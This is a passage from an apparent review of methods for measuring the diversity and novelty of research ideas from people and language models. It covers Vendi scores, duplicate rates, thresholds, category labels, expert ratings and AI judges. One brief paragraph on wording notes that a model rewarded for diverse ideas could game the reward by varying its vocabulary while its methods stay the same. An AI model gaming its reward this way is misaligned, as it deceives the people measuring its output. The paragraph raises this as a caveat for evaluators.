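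The effective number comes from ecology, where it is the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. It is easier to interpret than entropy in bits. When the field went from an even three-way split to 80%, 10% and 10%, its entropy fell from 1.58 bits to 0.92, and its effective number of methods fell from 3 to 1.9. Entropy suits sets whose ideas fall into recognisable families, such as the methods that automated alignment researchers choose.

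The effective number of categories depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Suppose 40 of 100 ideas retrain the model, 30 filter its answers and 30 monitor its internal activity. The effective number is 3.0. If a second analyst divides retraining into four kinds with ten ideas each, the effective number rises to 5.2. Entropy treats ideas in one category as identical and any two categories as equally different, however close they are. A comparison over time therefore needs one fixed list of categories, which has no place for an approach that nobody had thought of when the list was drawn up.

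### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng wanted an effective number that needs no categories. Their method starts with a table K that holds the similarity between every pair of ideas, so it has n rows, n columns and 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives n numbers that indicate how much of the set's variation lies along each of its independent directions. With cosine similarity the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part that category shares play in entropy:

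Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. The score is n when the ideas are all unrelated and 1 when they are all the same. For the ideas A, B and C, whose similarities were 0.96, 0 and 0.28, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. That seems about right, since A and B are nearly the same idea.

The table below applies the score to the flattery and privacy example, with one set added. The four ideas in the added set pair each of two problems (flattery and privacy) with each of two methods (retraining and filtering). Two ideas have a similarity of 0.5 if they share the problem or the method, and 0 if they share neither.

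| Four ideas | Pairwise distances | Mean distance | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0 (two pairs), 1 (four pairs) | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Two problems crossed with two methods | 0.5 (four pairs), 1 (two pairs) | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 2.83 |
| Every pair equally related | 0.667 (six pairs) | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 |

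The crossed set illustrates Friedman and Dieng's point about features that vary together. In the set of identical pairs, the problem determines the method. In the crossed set, problem and method vary independently, so there is more variety. The Vendi score is higher for the crossed set, but the mean distance is the same for both sets.

Exact copies affect the score only by changing each idea's share of the set. Ninety copies of one idea and ten of an unrelated one score 1.38, the same as a set of just those two ideas weighted 0.9 and 0.1. Copying every idea in a set once leaves the score unchanged.

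*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the measure to a family of scores that differ in a setting called the order. The original score has order 1. Scores of low order give more weight to rare items, while the score of infinite order, which equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, is the most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication. The choice matters even in the table above, where the largest eigenvalue is 1/2 in all three rows, so every set scores 2 at infinite order.

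With text embeddings, the effective number can be far lower than the number of distinct ideas. Different proposals on the same topic share much of their vocabulary, so their similarity is rarely close to 0. If every pair in a set of 50 proposals is 0.35 apart, the set's Vendi score is 7.2, even if an expert would call them 50 different ideas. A hundred proposals spaced the same way would score 9.4. The score is therefore best used to compare sets of equal size under the same embedding model.

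*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of language models that generate ideas together. The Vendi score and the mean pairwise distance ranked the ways of organising the group almost identically. This agreement is weak evidence that either measure is valid, because both are computed from the same embeddings and any flaw in the embeddings would affect them alike. A measure of distinct word sequences, which doesn't use embeddings, sometimes gave a different ranking.

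### Counting duplicates

The duplicate rate is the most intuitive of the four measures. It requires a similarity threshold t, above which two ideas count as the same:

duplicate rate = (number of ideas whose similarity to some earlier idea in the set exceeds t) / n

This rule counts only ideas that repeat an earlier one, so the set of two identical pairs has a duplicate rate of 50%, or two ideas out of four. If it counted every idea that has a duplicate anywhere in the set, the rate would be 100%.

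A duplicate rate also means little without the size of the sample. Imagine a generator that can produce only N ideas, all equally likely. The expected number of distinct ideas in n draws is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

A generator that draws uniformly at random from N = 100 possible ideas, with repeats allowed, produces about 18.2 distinct ideas in 20 draws (91%), about 87 in 200 draws (43%), and 100 in 4,000 draws (2.5%). Because the share of distinct ideas falls as the batch grows, the same generator would seem to repeat itself rarely in a test of 20 draws and almost always in a test of 4,000.

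The best-known duplicate count for research ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, hoping to find a few excellent ones. The prompt listed the titles of the ideas generated so far and told the model not to repeat them. After they removed every idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one, about 200 per topic (5%) remained. The share of new ideas fell with each batch and the running total levelled off, so generating more would have added little. Experts still rated this system's ideas as more novel than human ones.

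The levelling-off is more informative than the 5%, because the percentage depends on how many ideas are generated. A generator with exactly 200 equally likely ideas would also yield 5% distinct ideas in 4,000 draws, but 63% in 200 draws and 95% in 20. Real generators favour some ideas over others, so they start repeating ideas sooner and keep producing the occasional rare one for longer. Unlike a single percentage, a plot of distinct ideas against ideas generated shows both effects.

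Newer models show the same dependence on sample size. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave a language model the same request in 99 separate sessions. Of GPT-4o's 990 ideas, 47.8% were distinct, compared with 98.8% of the people's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more recent model, the share was 36.6%. But when Deng and colleagues drew pools of 100 ideas from the same data, the share of distinct ideas averaged 86.4% for GPT-4o and 99.3% for the people, which narrowed the gap between them from 51 percentage points to 13.

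Anyone comparing two sources of ideas should therefore repeatedly draw samples of equal size from both and compare the averages. Comparing a field over time is harder because a field usually publishes more papers each year, so its duplicate rate would rise even if researchers drew on the same range of ideas.

### Where to put the threshold

Si and colleagues chose 0.8 after looking at pairs of ideas by eye, and they published three of the pairs. All six ideas concern how to make a language model report its confidence accurately:

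| Pair of ideas | What they have in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing; Contextual Confidence Oscillation | Both repeatedly reassess confidence. One narrows or widens an interval around the answer, and the other tracks confidence while the model works through the question. | 0.70 |
| Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting; Quantum Superposition Prompting | Both have the model hold several possible answers at once, each with a weight, and derive its uncertainty from them. | 0.77 |
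| Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition; Semantic Fractal Decomposition | Both break a question into ever smaller parts, rate confidence in each part and combine the ratings. | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.8, only the fractal pair counts as a duplicate. At 0.75 the quantum pair does too, and at 0.65 all three pairs do. Many readers would probably merge the quantum pair, which suggests that 0.8 was lenient and that fewer than 200 ideas per topic were distinct. But a threshold of 0.65 would also have merged the pair at the top of the table, which a specialist might want to keep apart.

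A threshold is also specific to one embedding model. Si and colleagues used the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Deng and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, both with a threshold of 0.8. The two models can assign different similarities to the same pair, so equal thresholds don't make the duplicate rates comparable. It is better to report the rate at several thresholds and have people check a sample of pairs near each one.

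Chains of similar ideas create another difficulty. Suppose ideas P and Q have a similarity of 0.82, as do Q and R, but P and R have only 0.60. Deng and colleagues follow an earlier method that links every pair above the threshold and counts each connected group as one concept, so P, Q and R count as one even though P and R differ. Under Si and colleagues' rule, the count depends on the order in which the model produced the ideas. In the order P, Q, R, both later ideas are duplicates and one idea is left. In the order P, R, Q, only Q is a duplicate and two are left. In a pool of thousands, long chains could merge many quite varied ideas.

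A duplicate rate and an average distance can also rank the same methods differently. Deng and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-4o's ideas more varied. One gave each session the persona of a random ordinary person, such as a retired politician or a veterinary technician. Another had the model list short titles, revise them to differ more from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. Personas produced a higher share of distinct ideas (97.9% against 78.0%), but revising titles scored higher on a measure based on each idea's distance from the average of the others (9.3 against 8.5 on a scale of 0 to 100). Perhaps personas removed near-copies but left most ideas fairly close to the average. A developer who wants to avoid paying for the same experiment twice would choose personas, though revising titles might be better for overall spread.

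### Wording

Embeddings capture style as well as content, so wording can distort any score based on them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), which tests diversity measures on sets of short sentences, distinguishes form-based diversity, where the sentences share few words, from content-based diversity, where they say different things about the same subject. Requiring the same subject is useful for research ideas too, because an off-topic proposal raises the average distance between ideas without adding an approach to the problem.

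Deng and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. Two people in their study suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, in different words, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. No threshold can classify both pairs correctly, because any value low enough to merge the two fruit suggestions would also merge the kettlebell and the jump rope.

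Both errors make people's ideas look more varied than those of AI models. Deng and colleagues therefore built a measure that doesn't use embeddings. A language model assigned each product idea one of nine fitness purposes, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. They then counted how many of the 810 possible combinations appeared in a set, and averaged the number of dimensions, out of three, on which pairs of ideas differed.

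The gap between people and models shrank in some comparisons but did not disappear. In pools of 100 ideas, people covered 59 combinations on average and GPT-4o covered 40. Measured in standard deviations of the pool scores, the gap was 4.6 for the share of distinct concepts, 5.0 to 6.8 for the three category-based measures, and 16.4 for the score based on distance from the average idea. The distance-based score seems to have magnified the gap a good deal, while the share of distinct concepts did not. Deng and colleagues conclude that these figures don't establish one true size for the gap.

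Categories have weaknesses too. GPT-4o labelled the ideas here and had also written some of them, though the results held when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labelling. Three labels also describe an idea only coarsely, so two quite different running apps that both aim at motivation would count as the same idea.

Researchers could instead keep the embeddings but remove differences in style first. To keep reviews fair, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every human and AI proposal in one format and tone before reviewers read them. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same rewriting could be done before measuring diversity.

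Rewriting risks changing the ideas. A model asked to tidy up a rough proposal may fill a gap with a standard technique or replace an unusual term with a familiar one. Either change would make the proposals more alike, so the measured diversity would understate that of the original ideas. In the study by Si and colleagues, the first author checked all 49 human proposals against their rewritten versions, which would not be feasible for 4,000. For a large set, checking a random sample would give an estimate of how often the content changes. Rewriting the set with two different models would also show whether the diversity score depends on the choice of model.

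Wording becomes a bigger problem when a model is trained to produce diverse ideas. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe training schemes that give higher rewards to ideas further from the others in their set. A model could earn these rewards by varying its vocabulary, which would raise a diversity score based on the same embeddings even if the proposed methods stayed the same.

### Within groups and across groups

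*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* also measured how supplied papers affect diversity. For each of 15 machine-learning topics, a model received ten lists of eight papers, one at a time, and wrote five ideas from each list. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the papers, such as taking the most cited or following references from a core paper, with a baseline in which the model received only the topic. The experiment, including a later comparison of model versions, produced 45,000 ideas from ten models with downloadable weights.

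They calculated the mean pairwise distance among the five ideas written from the same list, averaged over the lists (within-set diversity), and among all 50 ideas on the topic (overall diversity). In the main comparison, which used four models from 2025, supplying papers lowered within-set diversity by 5.6% to 17.9%, depending on how the papers were chosen. But four of the five methods of choosing papers raised overall diversity, by 10.2% to 18.1%. The ideas became more alike when the models read the same papers and less alike when they read different ones.

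The fifth method, which follows chains of citations backwards and forwards in time, reduced overall diversity by only 0.8%. Its reading lists were also the most alike, with an average distance of 0.046 between their centres, against 0.066 to 0.115 for the other four methods. The variety of the ideas seems to have depended partly on the variety of the reading lists.

In a follow-up with 20 ideas per list, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* reports that two ideas from the same list shared the same most influential paper for a given part, such as the approach, about 39% to 43% of the time. If every paper were equally likely to be the most influential, the figure would be 12.5%. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources were also more diverse (correlation 0.70). The experiment did not force models to use different sources, so the correlation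 doesn't show that forcing them to would make the ideas more varied.

Whether AI agents narrow a field may thus depend on which papers their operators give them. A laboratory that gives every agent the same ten key papers would probably get less variety than one that gives each agent a different list. An evaluator who measured diversity within one agent's output might conclude that literature narrows ideas, while one who pooled all the agents' output might conclude that it broadens them.

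Overall diversity has its own weakness, since it can stay high even when each list repeats a single idea. Fifty ideas in ten lists of five form 1,225 pairs, of which only 100 are within the same list. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 within lists and 0.40 between them, so the overall average is 0.39. If a model instead wrote the same idea five times in every list, the overall average would fall only to 0.37, although the set would contain just ten distinct ideas, a duplicate rate of 80%. Reporting within-set diversity separately, as this study does, avoids the problem.

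Supplying papers also helped less with newer models. On average across all five methods, it raised overall diversity by 0.015 for the 2025 models and lowered it by 0.015 for their 2026 successors. Diversity with papers hardly changed between generations, but the newer models' ideas were more varied without them. Results differed between model families, and a conclusion about one model may not hold for its next version.

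Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, raised the average quality score of the 2026 models' ideas from 5.7 to 6.0 out of 10, as judged by another language model. Overall diversity fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.413.

### Which kinds of idea a set contains

Distances and duplicate counts don't show what the ideas have in common. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, addressed this by sorting ideas into types. They started from 11,683 papers published in *Nature Communications* or at three leading machine-learning conferences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine language models then each proposed a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, giving every human idea nine AI counterparts.

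Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each idea one of seven opportunity labels and one of seven method labels. The opportunity is the reason the study is worth doing, such as a contradiction between findings, a missing explanation or literatures that nobody has connected. Methods include formal derivation, a new artefact and a synthesis of existing approaches. Chen, Zhao and Cohan report normalised entropy, the entropy H divided by its maximum, log₂ 7, so 1 means an even spread over all seven labels.

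Entropy shows how concentrated a set is but not where. A set made up entirely of formal derivations has the same entropy as one made up entirely of syntheses. To compare the distributions directly, they used the total variation distance. With P(c) and Q(c) as the shares of label c in the two sets,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × (sum of |P(c) − Q(c)| over all labels c)

This distance is the share of one set that would have to change labels to match the other. For example, the distance between an even split over three methods and an 80–10–10 split is 0.47. They also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution is from the midpoint of the two.

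The table gives the main results, with the effective number of labels worked out from the entropies.

| | Human papers | Range over the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity is to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method is synthesis or unification | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of opportunities | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Effective number of opportunities (of 7) | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
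| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |
| Effective number of methods (of 7) | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |
| Total variation distance from human opportunities | – | 0.348 to 0.521 |
| Total variation distance from human methods | – | 0.211 to 0.391 |

The models often proposed combining existing lines of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan reduced each idea from the human papers and two of the models to one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the AI ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the AI ideas and 9.1% of the human ones. People changed one specific part of an existing method more often than the models did.

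A model could concentrate on a few types of idea and still write good proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human ones for identifying a precise bottleneck (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3), but 35% of the model's ideas would need a different opportunity label for their distribution to match the human one.

When two of the models worked from their own summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts, their distributions moved further from the human one. Extended reasoning had the same effect. It raised the share of ideas that connect separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* also found that variety fell with reasoning, using distances instead of labels and mostly different models.

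The study's design probably widened the gap. The instructions told the models to identify gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried other prompts and found the same preference, so the instructions are unlikely to explain all of it. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while nobody filtered the AI ideas. Researchers may think of many loose combinations and drop them before writing a paper. A fairer comparison might use ideas from researchers' notebooks or rejected grant applications, though these would be hard to collect.

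The labels also deserve some caution because they were checked only on published papers, not on AI-written proposals. GPT-5.4-mini agreed well with the human annotators on 150 papers, with Cohen's kappas of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods, but the same papers had been used to refine the categories. A model that habitually writes "bridge" and "unify" could receive a synthesis label for an idea that a human author would have described as a modification. The study used a language model to rewrite the human ideas as proposals, which should have removed some of this difference in style.

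The comparison also compares thousands of research teams with one model at a time, so a field in which researchers use different models might keep more variety than any row of the table suggests. The evidence is discouraging but limited to two models. Given the same starting papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78, respectively, to the human idea.

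## Novelty ratings by experts

An old idea described in new words can get a high distance score, but an expert who knows the literature may recognize it. Researchers therefore often use expert ratings to check automatic measures. However, experts disagree a good deal, and their novelty ratings also reflect how familiar an idea looks to them and how good they think it is.

### How researchers collect ratings

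The designers of a rating study must choose a scale, define novelty for the raters, recruit them, decide what they may learn about an idea's origin, and set the number of ratings per idea. Si and colleagues made these choices with unusual care when they compared human and AI ideas. Each of 49 language-processing researchers had ten days to write a proposal on one of seven topics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated proposals on the same topics. The researchers and the model used the same template, with fields for motivation, method and experiment plan.

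Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews. Two to four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, and gave their reasons. The form explained what the scores meant. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a proposal. Each reviewer received at least one of each kind, so a lenient reviewer was less likely to raise the average of only one group.

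In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out some of the same proposals, and 58 experts reviewed the finished projects.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the scientists' own research questions. A language model extracted the puzzle and factual background from each of 121,640 recent preprints, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models, including the one that did the extraction, proposed hypotheses. Authors who passed a test on the rating rules each scored five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to adopt the idea. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

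| Study | What experts rated | Experts | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, proposals | Human and AI proposals | 79 | 2 to 4 |
| Si and colleagues, finished projects | 43 short papers with code | 58 | 4 to 5 |
| Bao and colleagues | AI hypotheses about the rater's own question | 5,259 | 1 |

The advantage of Bao and colleagues' design is that a paper's author knows its question better than almost anyone else. But each hypothesis has only one rater, so the survey can't show how far a second expert would have agreed.

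### How far experts agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two ratings match. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) calculated this for the novelty scores of 98 proposals from Si and colleagues' first study. Two reviewers of the same proposal gave the same score 19.6% of the time, and scores within one point of each other 49.1% of the time.

Those figures are close to chance. Novelty scores in the study had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If two reviewers' scores were independent and roughly normally distributed with that spread, they would match about 16% of the time and fall within one point about 45% of the time.

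Si and colleagues measured agreement another way, by repeatedly splitting each proposal's reviewers into two random halves. They took the proposals that one half ranked in the top and bottom quarters and checked whether the other half agreed. It agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0% for an experiment in which two sets of reviewers judged papers at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Much of the difference is probably because proposals have no results for reviewers to judge.

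The best-known figure from Bao and colleagues' paper, 61% agreement on paired comparisons, comes from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, not from their survey. They looked at pairs of papers in which one reviewer's score favoured one of them, and checked how often another reviewer's scores favoured the same paper. These were general review scores, not novelty ratings. The two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, some harsher than others, so Bao and colleagues regard 61% as a minimum that a reliable automatic judge should exceed.

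Disagreement among raters also limits how well any measure can appear to do. *Navigating Ideation Space* argues that an automatic method can't be expected to agree with one expert more than experts agree with each other. That puts the limit too low. Suppose each rating is an idea's true novelty plus random error, with the errors independent, and the ratings of two experts correlate at r. A measure that captured true novelty perfectly would then have this correlation with the average of k experts:

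√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

If r is 0.25, a perfect measure would correlate at 0.50 with a single expert and 0.71 with the average of three. A modest correlation with ratings might therefore mean that the measure is poor or only that the ratings are noisy. An automatic method can also predict what experts think on average better than an individual expert can, because it doesn't have to share any one expert's errors.

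Noise matters less in comparisons between large groups. In Si and colleagues' study, where each group had more than 100 reviews, the standard error of a group's average novelty score was about 0.17 points. The average for one proposal with three reviews, again assuming r = 0.25, would typically be off by nearly a point, which is more than the difference Si and colleagues found between human and AI ideas.

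### Human and AI ideas before and after the work

Si and colleagues found that human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty and AI proposals averaged 5.64. A second set of AI proposals, which the first author had picked by hand from the generated ideas, averaged 5.81. The difference remained when Si and colleagues averaged the scores for each proposal, and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to human and AI proposals. The 70 reviewers in this last comparison scored AI proposals 0.94 points higher on average.

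Novelty scores for AI and human proposals overlapped a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, the score in a randomly chosen review of an AI proposal would be higher than the score in a randomly chosen review of a human one about 62% of the time.

The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked theirs in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also longer, at 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. Extra detail could make a proposal look more original, though the study didn't test this.

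In the follow-up, each participant named preferred topics and received a randomly chosen human or AI proposal from them, which gave 19 human and 24 AI projects. Participants worked for 103 hours on average and wrote a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. Each project then received four or five blind reviews on a form similar to the first one. The table gives the average scores, with each project counted once.

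| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty as a proposal | 4.91 | 5.78 |
| Novelty as a finished project | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Change in novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Change in excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
| Change in effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Change in overall score | −0.63 | −1.98 |

Novelty scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas (p = 0.025). Stricter reviewers alone can't explain the difference, since they would have marked down the human ideas too. Si and colleagues found no significant difference in novelty between the finished human and AI projects, so the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but the human ideas weren't shown to be more novel. Human projects did score significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality when each review counted separately, but the differences weren't significant when each project counted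 once. Both novelty averages were low. On the review form, a 5 meant that an idea had only incremental differences from existing work, too little to justify a paper of its own.

Trying out a method doesn't bring it closer to earlier papers, so at least one set of ratings must have measured something besides distance from earlier work. Reviewers of the proposals may have given too much credit to unfamiliar wording, and a full paper with code may have made the resemblance to known techniques easier to see. Reviewers spent 52 minutes on a finished project and 32 on a proposal. Gupta and Pruthi's finding that reviewers missed a renamed copy of a published method fits this explanation.

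Weak results may also have lowered the novelty scores. Ratings of effectiveness and excitement fell even further than ratings of novelty, and a reviewer who is disappointed with a project may mark it down on every criterion. Some AI proposals may also have been vague, and the people carrying them out may have filled the gaps with standard techniques. Showing new reviewers the finished method without the results would help separate these explanations. If the novelty score stayed near 4.7, disappointing results could not be the cause.

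Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores for proposals and scores for finished work.

### Novelty and unfamiliarity

Unlike a distance score, which has an explicit reference pool, an expert's rating depends on what that person has read and remembers, and this may differ considerably between raters. Reviewers can make part of their comparison visible by citing earlier work. In 80 of Si and colleagues' 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why a method wasn't new.

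Bao and colleagues had each scientist's own hypotheses, which are part of what that scientist already knew, and calculated their cosine similarity to the AI hypotheses that the scientist rated. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists rated an AI hypothesis about 0.3 points lower for novelty, 0.2 points higher for feasibility and 0.3 points higher for probability. They were also more willing to adopt it, by about 0.13 points more than these three ratings would predict.

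Probability influenced adoption more than novelty did. An extra point on probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 or 0.13 for an extra point on novelty or feasibility. By these estimates, if an idea is 0.1 more similar to the scientist's own, its lower novelty reduces willingness to adopt by about 0.04 points, while its higher probability and feasibility increase it by about 0.14. Adding the direct effect of similarity, 0.13, gives a net increase of roughly 0.23 points.

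The lower novelty ratings can be interpreted in two ways. The rating rules defined novelty as what an idea adds to the background and puzzle, which didn't include the authors' hypotheses. By that definition, an idea shouldn't be rated lower for resembling those hypotheses, and the scientists were rating how surprised they were. But the authors had already posted their hypotheses in a preprint, so an AI hypothesis close to one of them did repeat existing work. A scientist who gave it a lower rating was comparing it with a larger and arguably better set of ideas than the rules specified.

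The finding about adoption matters more for the narrowing of research ideas. If scientists prefer AI proposals close to their own work, their choices could reduce variety even when the proposals themselves are varied. However, the survey measured only stated willingness to adopt proposals, and about 5% of the invited scientists supplied usable ratings. Respondents resembled the rest in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI, but they may have differed in their attitude to AI ideas, which Bao and colleagues couldn't observe for nonrespondents.

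### Novelty and quality

Raters may also mistake quality for novelty. In Si and colleagues' first study, novelty scores correlated with excitement at 0.72 and with the overall score at 0.73, but with feasibility at −0.07. So reviewers didn't simply give good proposals high marks for everything. But the high correlations don't show whether reviewers gave ideas higher overall scores because they valued novelty, or called ideas novel because they liked them.

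Liu and Zhai conclude that ICLR reviewers' novelty scores can't be separated from a paper's general quality, partly because no measure correlated with the scores among accepted papers alone. That part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost all the accepted papers had high novelty ratings. This left little variation to predict, so even a good measure of novelty might have failed. For technical novelty, the sample had 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated papers, of which 89 were accepted. Of the 200 papers, 187 were either high-rated and accepted or low-rated and rejected, which implies that 88 of the accepted papers were high-rated and one was low-rated. For empirical novelty, the corresponding numbers are 95 and one.

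Reviewers also reject papers for lacking novelty, so we should expect some link between novelty and acceptance. Better evidence that quality affected the comparison is that RAG-Novelty matched the ratings just as well when it was given a random other paper's summary of related work. The reviewers' ratings therefore reflect something that a model can see in a title and abstract alone. Liu and Zhai identify this as quality, but it could partly be a confident account of what is new, which people who write strong papers are presumably good at giving.

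A better sample would contain papers of similar quality that differ in novelty. It could include competent replications and sound applications of known methods, which a reviewer can respect and still rate low on novelty. Conferences such as ICLR accept few such papers, which is partly why their reviews can't be used for this comparison.

### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

The largest collection of novelty ratings comes from the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a prize competition that RAND Europe helped to run. Under its rules, the team whose scores best replicated the experts' ratings would receive £300,000. The organisers drew a random sample of recent publications from all disciplines and gave experts in the relevant field the full text (Demes 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*). The thirty teams never saw the ratings, and the people who scored the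 entries didn't know which team had submitted each one.

The organisers didn't define novelty in advance. According to Anajama, they wanted to allow for new theories, methods, datasets, discoveries and combinations of existing ideas. An expert in one field might therefore have rated how surprising a result was, while an expert in another rated how original a technique was. Without a set definition, the ratings are a fair record of what scientists call novel, but scores from different fields may not measure the same thing.

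A team from the Jülich research centre in Germany won in June 2026 with a system called LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance). A language model reads the paper and a selection of the works it cites, and reconstructs what researchers knew at the time and which questions were open. It then collects and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty, and gives a score from 0 to 100, an interval for its confidence and a written justification.

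Neither Anajama nor Demes reports how closely LENS matched the experts, or how many ratings each paper received. Over 41,000 experts rated 37,480 papers, about 1.1 experts per paper. If each expert rated one paper, most papers had a single rating, and even a perfect measure would correlate only moderately with the ratings. Demes writes that LENS came top on most criteria, while the press release *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026) reports that it came top on all of them. The press release also gives the dataset as 100,000 papers, so perhaps the teams scored more papers than the experts did.

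Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, which co-hosted the competition, told Anajama that a computer can detect the consensus among experts more reliably than a given human can. This is plausible, because averaging cancels individual errors and a model may learn what many experts' judgments have in common. But matching the consensus is not the same as measuring novelty, because if the experts' shared judgments mix novelty with quality, the system that best matches them will too.

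The Jülich team seems comfortable with this. In the press release, Samuel Kieling, one of the developers, says that novelty for them "does not simply mean dissimilarity" and that a work's contribution to scientific progress matters. By that definition, an unusual but useless idea should get a low score. This may suit a funder looking for important papers. But checking whether AI agents keep proposing the same things requires a score for difference alone, and LENS would partly measure contribution as well.

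LENS also relies on a paper's reference list to identify earlier work. If the authors didn't cite a paper that anticipated theirs, LENS can recognise the overlap only if the language model learned about that paper in training. Liu and Zhai's planted copies would be a good test of this weakness, especially if the copied paper were left out of the reference list.

The competition tested LENS only on journal articles. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, asked its users in September 2026 whether it should publish such scores. Demes lists preprints and conference papers among the types of work that may need further validation. Short proposals by AI agents differ even more from journal articles, since many have no results and some have no reference list.

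### Language models as substitute raters

Expert time is scarce, so many evaluations of AI ideas use a language model as the judge. Si and colleagues tested five such judges on the proposals that their reviewers had ranked highest and lowest. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing proposals in pairs, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer agreed 43.3% of the time. The same pairwise method had identified the accepted paper in pairs of ICLR submissions 71.4% of the time, so its accuracy on papers didn't carry over to proposals. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so the pairwise judge's low score on proposals doesn't by itself show that it is a poor judge.

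In a larger test, Bao and colleagues held back 5,000 pairs of hypotheses from their survey, each pair rated by one scientist, and tested methods of predicting which hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel. Measures of unusual word sequences, embedding distance and text predictability did about as well as guessing, as did three models already trained to predict human preferences. Three language-model judges from 2025 scored each hypothesis separately, using the scientists' rating rules, and picked the right one in 30% to 43% of pairs.

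Results below 50% suggest that the judges gave both hypotheses the same score, which couldn't count as a correct prediction. Bao and colleagues report that the judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. When the judges compared the two hypotheses directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question without altering its meaning. Sternlicht and colleagues also found that judgments changed with the prompt.

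The test was difficult for every method. Each scientist rated five hypotheses about the same puzzle, so the true differences in novelty may have been small, and each rating came from only one person. The embedding score measured distance from the puzzle and its background, not from a pool of earlier papers, so its failure is weak evidence about the nearest-paper scores that other researchers use.

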